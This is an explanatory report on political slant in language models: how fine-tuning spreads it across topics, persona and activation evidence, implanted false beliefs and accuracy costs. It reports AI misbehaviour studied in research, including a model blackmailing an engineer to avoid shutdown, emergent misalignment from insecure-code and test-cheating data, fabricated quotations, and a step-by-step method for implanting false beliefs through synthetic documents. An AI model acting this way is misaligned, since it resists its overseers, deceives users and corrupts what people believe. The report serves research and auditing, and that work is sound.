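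Outside the original subject, the effect of prompting depended heavily on the direction of the slant. Right-leaning examples in the prompt produced an average shift of about −0.01 over the ten subjects in the table, compared with −0.20 after training. Left-leaning examples produced +0.15, about three-quarters of the effect of training. Graham and colleagues conclude that prompting falls well short of fine-tuning outside the original subject, but measured by average shift, this is true mainly for the right-leaning slant.

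The prompt also told the model to apply the examples' perspective to "all topics", yet right-leaning examples moved its answers on criminal justice 0.11 to the *left*. This is plausibly because any set of opinionated examples makes GPT-4.1's answers more opinionated, and its default answers outside economics lean left. If so, the right-leaning slant seems not to spread to other topics only because the model's existing lean cancels it out. The same prompt might spread the slant further in a model without that lean.

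Prompting had one clear advantage on both sides, since examples in the prompt were not enough to produce the extreme answers. Graham and colleagues reported this result at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

### Older models, smaller effects and dilution

An earlier study found that training on openly partisan answers about one subject also slants a model's answers on others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, collected about 6,000 questions on guns and crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers from one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning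 answers about race.

As few as 100 training examples could be enough to spread a slant to another topic. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama's answers on immigration went from roughly neutral to about −0.7 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A hundred right-leaning answers barely moved it on immigration but moved it well to the right on race and the economy. The shifts in this study look larger than those in GPT-4.1 partly because the study's template told the model to take a distinct political position, which an ordinary user would rarely do.

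Both models initially leaned left. Kristina Lerman, who worked on the study, cautions in Blumenthal's *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* that new biases can overcorrect the old ones. On some subjects, the models ended up further to the right than they had been to the left.

The effect is weaker in at least one other model. Graham and colleagues repeated their experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model whose parameters Google has released. Training on left-leaning economics answers produced an average shift of +0.087, and training on right-leaning ones produced a shift of −0.039. Balanced answers moved the model further right than the right-leaning ones did, with a shift of −0.060. The versions differed more clearly on forced-choice questions, where left-leaning picks fell by 18 percentage points after right-leaning training and by 6.5 after balanced training. Longer training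 and larger changes to the model increased the spread, so the training setup may explain some of the difference from GPT-4.1.

Diluting the slanted data with ordinary questions reduced the spillover. The researchers retrained GPT-4.1 on the 200 economics answers mixed with 200 answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. The right-leaning spillover fell from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained significant on only two of ten subjects. The left-leaning spillover fell from +0.20 to +0.10 and remained significant on all ten. Right-wing extremity after right-leaning training fell from 0.40 to 0.22, still above the original model's 0.14. The researchers think the right-leaning slant weakened more because it opposes GPT-4.1's existing lean.

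Mixing openly political training data with far more general data may not stop its slant from spreading. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender with some 52,000 general ones, and the partisan answers still shifted Llama substantially on other subjects. The general answers alone also moved the model to the left, so "ordinary" data isn't necessarily neutral.

Another remedy is to suppress some of a model's internal units during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Wu, 2025), this reduced the spread by an average of 20% while keeping the intended slant.

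Several gaps limit what a deployer can conclude from the experiments on GPT-4.1. The researchers chose the test topics by hand, so they could only find spillover where they thought to look. They trained only one model on each training set, so their margins of error reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs. They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as most leading assistants now do.

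### Sports teams and insecure code

Political associations in the training data don't always produce a matching slant. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 answers naming favourite sports teams from the American South, and another on 98 answers naming teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

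Both models' political views changed in much the same way. On nine questions answered with a number from 0 to 9, both expressed more support than the original model for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. Each occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always gave 9.

Much of this change may have causes other than ideology. The original model tends to deny having opinions, and both training sets taught it to state preferences bluntly. The trained copies were also less coherent. When asked to explain a low score for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes defended the score, sometimes said it had meant to answer 9, and once replied that marriage equality is a basic human right. Terry suggests that some of the apparent change may be noise from a model that has become worse at answering.

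The best-known case of narrow training affecting unrelated behavior comes from coding rather than politics. In a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. Graham and colleagues recount that the models then behaved badly on unrelated tasks, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Others have reproduced it by training models on bad medical advice and on examples of models cheating on tests of their work.

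Those examples are harmful in themselves. A programmer who slips a security flaw into a customer's code is either careless or malicious, and Terry describes one hypothesis that the model learns the malice and applies it elsewhere. A dry answer in favour of taxing consumption isn't malicious, but it resembles the writing of people who tend to hold particular opinions about crime and the environment, and the model seems to learn some of those opinions along with the economics.

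A deployer or developer reviewing training data can look for insecure code or dangerous medical advice and remove it, but a slant is harder to catch. The slanted economics answers passed both human review and OpenAI's screening because no single answer had anything wrong with it. A reviewer can see the slant only by reading many answers together and noticing that they all favour the same side.

Harmless quirks can spread in a similar way. Terry mentions a later experiment by Betley and others in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as though it were living in the 19th century.

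### Training that stays narrow

Anthropic's experience suggests that it isn't easy for developers to give an assistant a good character, even though 200 answers about economics can change a model's views on relationships. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

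Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results in separate automated audits, which put it in other situations.

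Different data carried over much better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These look nothing like the test, where the model itself has to act, but training on them matched the best results of the direct approach with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

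As late as December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### What might decide whether a slant spreads

Some of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Graham and colleagues count any reliable change in the average answer as spread, so a shift of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a positive result. Anthropic wants a model that almost never blackmails anyone, so a fall from 22% to 15% is a failure. The same training could spread too widely for a deployer that wants a contained slant, but too weakly for a developer that wants dependable good behaviour.

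The two groups also tested different kinds of spread. The economics models were tested on new subjects, but the task was still to answer short questions. Anthropic found that its earlier training, almost all of it ordinary conversation, did not carry over well to tasks that required using software tools. Political training may likewise spread easily from tax to crime in a chat window, but less easily to an assistant choosing suppliers or sorting job applications. Neither group tested a political slant in such work.

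Another likely factor is whether the examples fit a recognisable kind of speaker. Conservative economics and a taste for country music both go with other conservative opinions in the text a model learned from. The music answers also contained small judgements about what is "real" or "filthy", which suggest much more of an outlook than a bare list of Southern teams does. Graham and colleagues report that their models seemed to take on particular personas, with opinions to match, rather than simply moving to the right or left. For example, a model trained to sound like a snobbish professor of classical music was hostile to transgender people but moved slightly left on the environment.

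Giving reasons probably helps a lesson generalize, as it did in Anthropic's dilemmas, but reasons can't be essential, since many of the music answers were only a sentence or two long. Tone may matter too. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's familiar tone, the judged shifts shrank to −0.13 and +0.16, perhaps because the model treated the answers less as the words of a new character. In the forced-choice test, however, the chatbot version of the right-leaning answers moved the model more than the academic version did, so a deployer can't rely on a friendly tone to contain its slant.

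A model's earlier training can change what it learns from the same fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before fine-tuning them on the usual alignment examples. Two models given the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Training on the same slanted answers could therefore produce a slant that stays contained in one company's model but spreads in another's. A deployer that rents a model usually can't see the earlier training that makes the difference.

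## What a trained slant changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers who have a model's parameters can read these numbers, compare them before and after fine-tuning, and alter them while the model writes. They can use these methods to investigate why fine-tuning on 200 answers about economics changes what a model writes about prisons. Most of the work so far concerns harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code, so applying it to political slant relies partly on analogy.

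### Why a speaker may be easier to learn than a topic

Opinions that tend to appear together in human writing may also be linked in a model. Fine-tuning makes the deployer's answers more probable, and one easy way to do that is to make the model write like the kind of person who gives them.

A toy calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model writes as a conservative economist with probability *w* and as a neutral one otherwise:

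P(answer) = w × P(answer | conservative) + (1 − w) × P(answer | neutral)

The conservative recommends a consumption tax 60% of the time and the neutral economist 20%. If *w*, the conservative's weight, is 0.1, the model recommends the tax 24% of the time. If training raises *w* to 0.9, the model recommends it 56% of the time. But *w* affects every other question too. If the conservative favours longer prison sentences 70% of the time and the neutral economist 30%, the same training raises the model's support for them from 34% to 66%, even though none of the training examples were about prisons.

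The model could instead learn a rule for tax questions alone. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared a broad and a narrow solution that a model can learn from harmful training data. The broad one fitted the training examples better and was less affected by small disturbances. The researchers needed an extra penalty during training to reach the narrow one.

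Graham and colleagues inferred their models' personas from the answers, not from the activations.

### The evidence for personas

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied the internal activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into *features*, each of which tends to activate on a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. To see which of these changed the model's behaviour, they *steered* it with each one, adding the feature's direction to the activations as the model wrote.

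The most powerful feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the misbehaving models suppressed the behaviour. Several other powerful features responded to sarcasm.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method from Anthropic's work on "persona vectors".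 This method compares a model's activations under an instruction to be evil with those under an instruction to be kind, and treats the difference as a direction for evil. Narrow fine-tuning moves the model along such directions.

None of these experiments looked for a conservative or progressive persona. The closest political evidence comes from Zhang, Yang and Wu, who reduced the spread of a slant by suppressing some of a model's units. Graham and colleagues describe these units as "general political neurons" that link one topic to another. We would expect shared units if the model had learned a partisan persona, but there is another possible explanation.

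### Overlap and distance

A model has to represent far more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so it stores them in directions that partly overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activations 10 units along one also moves them 3 units along the other. Training that strengthens "taxes discourage investment" could therefore strengthen a neighbouring concept without the model inferring anything about a speaker. Graham and colleagues cite research that explains emergent misalignment this way, and other research suggesting that correlations in the training data determine which concepts interfere with each other. If that is right, this explanation, too, depends on which opinions occur together in human text.

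Li and colleagues reject the idea that harmful training gives a model a general evil persona. Using the model's activations before fine-tuning, they measured how far 822 prompts that could plausibly draw harmful answers lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the method worked best, so it overstates how well distance predicts any single answer.

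Models simply instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the resulting misbehaviour by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) likewise found that they could use a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

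These results are evidence against a persona that takes over every answer equally, but only weak evidence against one that is stronger in some contexts than others. Distance helps predict where behaviour will change, and a persona helps explain what it will change into.

The limited political evidence fits a mixture. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that the ideological shift from training on liberal or conservative conversations shrank as questions became less related to the training data, but still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. The country-music result in the previous section is hard to explain by distance alone, because songs and party platforms have little in common beyond a shared audience. But they may be closer in a model's activations than they seem to a reader, and Graham and colleagues did not report measuring that.

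### One axis for two parties

To study how a language model represents politics, Vanderbilt University political scientist Wendy Tam fed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta (*The Amplifying Mirror*, 2026). At each of the model's 32 layers, she trained a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each of the layer's 4,096 activations by a weight and adds the results into a score. The weights define an axis through the activations, running from Democratic (low scores) to Republican (high scores).

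At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Its AUC was 0.935 on tweets outside its training set. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. AUC and accuracy measure different things, but the gap suggests that the activations contain party information that doesn't reach the model's answer. The probe may have partly learned the habits of particular politicians rather than parties, if their tweets appeared in both the training and test sets.

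A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Tam also intervened. *Ablation* removes the part of the activations *h* that lies along the axis *ŵ*, and *amplification* pushes them further along it in either direction:

ablation: h − (h · ŵ)ŵ  amplification: h + αŵ

Tam tried this on 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues.

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right |
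|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would… | Gives every American comprehensive cover | "a nightmare for taxpayers", in words attributed to a Republican congressman |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would… | Raises earnings, citing the Economic Policy Institute | Costs the average family $1,200 a year, citing the Cato Institute |
| Best places in the US to move to | Austin, Portland, Denver, Seattle | Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City, Tulsa |
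| Best energy source for a home | Depends on several factors | Depends on several factors |

Steering the model along the axis doesn't always produce the intended slant. When steered to the right, the model defended enlarging the Supreme Court as constitutional, and it opposed repealing Obamacare when steered in either direction. Ablating the axis didn't guarantee neutrality either, as the model still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care.

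The invented evidence matters most for honesty. The steered model attributed quotations to real politicians and doctors, usually ones whose side fit the quotation, but Tam could find no record that they had said them. This happened even at the weakest steering setting. However, ablation also produced an invented byline, and the published examples don't show what the unmodified model wrote. Small models often make up sources, so it isn't clear how much of the fabrication came from the slant.

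### What alignment training leaves behind

Llama 3.1 8B also comes as a base model, without the post-training that makes it an assistant. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gave both versions 84 prompts and scored their activations on the same axis. The base model's scores spanned a range of 1.75, compared with 0.40 for the assistant's. Asked to complete "The Heritage Foundation promotes…", the base model wrote in the foundation's own voice, while the assistant described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

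Tam concludes that alignment training disconnects partisan structure from the model's output instead of deleting it. She identified five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. None of them activated in the assistant on any prompt. When she activated the Biden feature artificially, the base model produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the assistant's descriptions of them stayed neutral. In the earlier experiments, however, steering the same assistant along the full partisan axis had changed the politics of its output.

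If so, a deployer's examples may only need to reconnect something already in the model, which would help explain why a few hundred are enough. Tam did not test this in either paper, since she did not fine-tune a model on partisan answers.

Tam trained the axis on the assistant's activations, so the base model's scores on it are not a reliable measure of partisanship. The assistant's scores were slightly on the Republican side even when its text was balanced. Most of that offset was a constant that came from the tweets Tam used to train her sparse autoencoder. Much of the rest came from a feature for numbered lists and formal citations, a style that Republicans used more in those tweets. The main limitation is that nearly everything known about this axis comes from one small model released in 2024, and a larger model could represent politics differently.

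### Does a slanted model believe what it says?

Companies could also try to change what a model takes to be true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, a study by researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and elsewhere, tested how deeply this can go. Their most effective method is synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, for example one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
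2. Have a model write a wide variety of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then revise them.
3. Fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document starts with a tag that the model doesn't learn to produce. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions.

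The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B and tested in three ways how deeply the model believed each one. To see whether the model used the claim, they gave it related work, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To see whether it defended the claim, they told the model it had just been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained probes to separate true statements from false ones and checked how the probes classified the implanted claim.

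A model given a persuasive system prompt applied the false claim to related work but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept defending the claim, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent of it. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model with this implanted belief used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but it could find the mistake in a text that stated the law when the researchers asked it to. This is probably because such a claim conflicts with many other facts. A different law of gravity would change planets' orbits and the length of the year, and each conflict gives the model another way to recover the truth.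 A false report that a golfer turned down a contract has almost no such consequences. In a stricter test, probes for implanted falsehoods detected most of them, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about slightly earlier events.

This suggests that a political claim such as "no study has ever found job losses" would be hard to implant, because the model has read about many studies that did. An invented study of one city's restaurants last year would be much easier to implant, and users would find it harder to recognise as false.

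Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, not values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to testing a slant, using synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. Training on these documents changed the model's attitude on directly related questions but not its behaviour on other tasks, whereas training on the liberal and conservative conversations changed both. A deployer that fine-tunes on conversations may therefore spread its slant to more tasks than one that fine-tunes on documents.

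### Lies, sincere errors and inventions

When a slant leaves a model's knowledge intact, the model represents any false statement it produces as false, so asserting it is a lie. The prompted models seem to fit this description, since they returned to the true answer under pressure. The evidence from their activations is less clear, because an ordinary truth probe classified many of the prompted falsehoods as true. When training changes the model's belief, the false statement is a sincere error and the deployer is the dishonest one, as in the example of the detective's pill.

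Real models won't always fall clearly on one side. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, warns that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs that one can look up. In the gravity example, the same model accepted the law in one task and rejected it in another.

It is also unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning on slanted answers mainly changes the persona. If it does, the model's factual knowledge could survive, and the damage would come through omission and loaded wording. Some evidence on personas supports this. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate. However, steering with one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors, so changing the persona can also affect accuracy.

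The quotations that Tam's model invented are a different problem. The model probably had no belief about whether the congressman had said those words, and produced what such a speaker would likely say. A test that looks for a conflict between statement and belief could miss these quotations, but the standard of negligent falsehood described earlier would cover them.

### Keeping the lesson narrow

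If a slant spreads because the examples imply a certain kind of speaker, giving the model another explanation for the examples may help. In their version of this, called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt during fine-tuning that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it when people use the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

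The probable mechanism is that the prompt leaves the model less to learn. At each word fragment, training pushes the model towards the wanted one with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If the prompt raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the model changes less in general.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on harmless but unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made the model misbehave more broadly. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the models still learned the narrow habits. The wording had to describe the problem, since a similar prompt that did not mention flawed code had no such effect.

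A deployer could try the same with politics, such as by training on conservative economics under a prompt that calls the assistant conservative about everything. Tan and colleagues' main experiments don't cover this. Inoculating against Spanish removed the Spanish, so inoculating against conservatism might also remove the economic slant the deployer wanted. Inoculation can also hide a trait without removing it. A prompt the researchers had never used in training, such as "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misbehaviour in inoculated models. A political slant might likewise reappear when a user mentions a related subject.

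Another option is to repair the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 correct examples. Training on secure code removed almost all the misbehaviour, and training on accurate health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so unrelated examples seem to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour more than the original coding habit. A deployer wants roughly the same result for a slant, which should remain without affecting other behaviour. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about quick repairs. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to fix a model almost at once, though a difference in answer length largely explained the effect.

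Removing a harmful direction from the activations is riskier. Li and colleagues tested this on a model that had been trained on bad medical advice and misbehaved in 4.5% of its answers. Removing a direction extracted from that same model reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing a direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

Activations may be more useful as a warning. In GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misbehaviour. A comparable check for political features would need access to the model's activations, which a deployer that rents a model usually doesn't have.

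## What a slant costs in accuracy and honesty

In several experiments, politically slanted models made more false statements than unslanted ones. But deployers who add a slant often make other changes too, such as training the model on careless text or telling it to win people over. Either change could make an assistant less accurate even without a slant.

### Role-play and social-media training

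Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, compared slanting a model through a system prompt with slanting it through fine-tuning. They prompted seven models to act as a left-wing or right-wing person, and also tested fine-tuned versions of two of the smaller ones, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The fine-tuning data, which nobody had checked for factual accuracy, came from an earlier project and drew on posts from Truth Social, a right-leaning social network, and left-leaning Reddit forums.

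To test whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' reasoning, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on formal logic and logical fallacies from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models.

| Correct answers in logic | Left-trained | Original | Right-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.6% | 26.6% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Right-leaning training lowered Mistral's score almost to that level but had practically no effect on Llama's. Left-leaning training lowered Llama's score by ten points and Mistral's by nearly six. Korver and colleagues attribute the losses to the quality of the data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the right-leaning data barely affected Llama. There was only one trained version of each kind, so Mistral's near-chance score could also be an accident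 of a single training run.

The researchers measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They selected 90 questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as stereotypes, conspiracies and religion, and 169 on political knowledge, such as law and economics. One question is where Barack Obama was born, and "Kenya" is among the listed wrong answers. Software compared each answer with lists of acceptable and unacceptable ones and marked it according to the closest match.

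Right-wing role-play lowered accuracy on the sensitive questions, particularly those about religion and conspiracies. Right-leaning fine-tuning tended to lower it further, and Mistral again did worst. Left-leaning fine-tuning seems to have improved answers to these questions.

Korver and colleagues conclude that stronger political alignment goes with less truthful answers, but their correlations don't show this. Their political scores run from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and have correlations of −0.51 to −0.60 with accuracy on the sensitive questions. A model at −8 is as slanted as one at +8, but the calculation treats the two as opposites. If left and right slants reduced accuracy equally, the correlation would be about zero. The negative correlations show only that models further to the right tended to be less accurate. To test the strength of the slant, the researchers would have needed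 to ignore the minus signs, as they did for their measures of anger and toxicity.

Even the rightward pattern appears on only one kind of question. It is absent from the 169 political-knowledge questions, where the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.03 and were indistinguishable from zero.

Left-slanted models did worse on another measure, toxicity. When Korver and colleagues asked the models to complete sentences about famous politicians, the left-slanted version in all nine pairs was more toxic about conservatives than the right-slanted version was about liberals. For Google's Gemma 3, the difference in toxicity between the two groups of politicians was 4.3 points on a 10-point scale after the left-wing prompt and 2.1 after the right-wing one. The choice of politicians may explain some of this, since some careers are easier to criticize than others.

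A second test avoided that problem by using invented people, such as a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami, and describing each one once as a liberal and once as a conservative. The two sides were closer on this test, with left-slanted versions favouring the liberals by 2.0 points on average and right-slanted versions favouring the conservatives by 1.5.

### What persuasion does to accuracy

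A campaign or advocacy group usually wants its assistant to change minds as well as lean one way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested what makes a model persuasive. About 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

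They then had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 of the models' factual claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. In a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were accurate. The share of likely misinformation ranged from 15% to 40% depending on the model, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research.

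Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | 78% → 62% for GPT-4o (March 2025) |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 points |
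| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 points |
| Telling the model to make up information (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 points |

When told to use facts and evidence (first row), GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts, and a larger share of them were false. This is a problem for deployers, because the instruction sounds like a safeguard. A model asked for that much evidence probably runs out of well-established facts and moves on to claims it is less likely to get right.

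False claims don't seem to make an AI more persuasive. Telling Llama to invent information made it no more convincing, and after accounting for the total number of claims in a conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate ones added anything. The number of claims mattered much more, and errors increased along with it.

With the most persuasive combination of methods, a model made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages across the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combination therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, roughly seven times the 0.9 implied by the study averages.

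### The gap between left and right

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) provides the best evidence that a rightward slant reduces accuracy more than a leftward one. In the American part of the study, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They instructed the chatbots to stick to facts, and another AI system with web access scored the accuracy of the chatbots' messages from 0 to 100.

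Chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower in all three countries, but by very different amounts. Some of the Canadian and Polish figures below combine coefficients from the study's supplementary tables.

| Contest and instructions | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| United States: Harris over Trump | 22.5 |
| Canada: Carney over Poilievre | 2.2 |
| Canada, chatbot told to avoid facts and evidence | 7.2 |
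| Poland: Trzaskowski over Nawrocki | 6.3 |
| Poland, chatbot not told to personalise its arguments | 11.7 |
| Massachusetts: for or against psychedelics | 1.0, could be chance |

These figures are differences between average scores, not error rates, so a gap of 22.5 points could mean that a few messages were entirely false or that many were slightly misleading.

The American gap also shrank during the conversation, because the pro-Trump chatbot was inaccurate mostly at the start. In the researchers' fitted model, its accuracy rose from about 53 in its first message to 83 in its fourth, while the pro-Harris chatbot's rose from about 88 to 92. The gap therefore fell from about 35 points to 9.

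Lin and colleagues also had 12 other models, including xAI's Grok-2, write an opening message to 400 of the participants. All 12 were also less accurate when arguing for Trump, by an average of 48.7 points.

In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) interpret the results as showing that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". This interpretation doesn't establish where the imbalances come from, and there are several possible sources.

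### Is the judge biased?

Conservatives could reasonably object that an AI system decided what was accurate. If models lean left, a model used as a judge may rate right-leaning content too harshly.

Lin and colleagues tested their judge on 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, while the fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at only 0.62. The judge was less reliable on articles the fact-checkers disagreed on, and political disputes tend to produce such disagreement. The researchers also showed 80 of the judge's verdicts on chatbot messages to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and on average the group agreed with each verdict.

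These checks are reassuring but incomplete. The crowd saw the judge's reasoning before deciding whether to agree with it, which made agreement easier than if they had started from a blank form. Averaging responses across the two parties could also hide verdicts that most Republicans rejected. If professional fact-checkers share a bias, a judge that matches them will have it too.

The judge also marked messages down for omissions, so its scores measure more than falsehood. It gave 100 to a passage that cited poll figures on how a woman president would handle education and praised Harris's integrity. It gave 90 to a passage that praised Trump's consistency on trade and immigration, on the grounds that the text did not specify "the nature of his conviction" and could give a fuller view of his economic record. One pair of passages doesn't establish a bias, but almost any campaign message would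 lose points if judged for omissions like these.

A referee raised a related problem in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the paper was then called. The referee asked whether a chatbot telling a voter that Trump managed the Covid pandemic effectively is making a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check. Other research also gives reason for caution about AI judges. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims by having them predict which of six ratings the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim.

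Still, a general bias against the right can't easily explain why the gap was 22.5 points in one country and 2.2 in another, or why it shrank from 35 points to 9 between the first message and the fourth. The judge would have to be biased against Trump in particular, and mainly when rating opening messages. Bias may have enlarged the American gap, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

### Where the errors might come from

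Another explanation is that expert opinion lies closer to one party's positions. If a party disputes something on which scientists largely agree, such as the human causes of climate change, a chatbot arguing for that party has to avoid the subject or get it wrong. This explanation fits the Massachusetts result, where neither side of the drugs question belonged clearly to one party and neither was less accurate. It fits the Canadian result less well, since arguing for a conservative there barely reduced accuracy.

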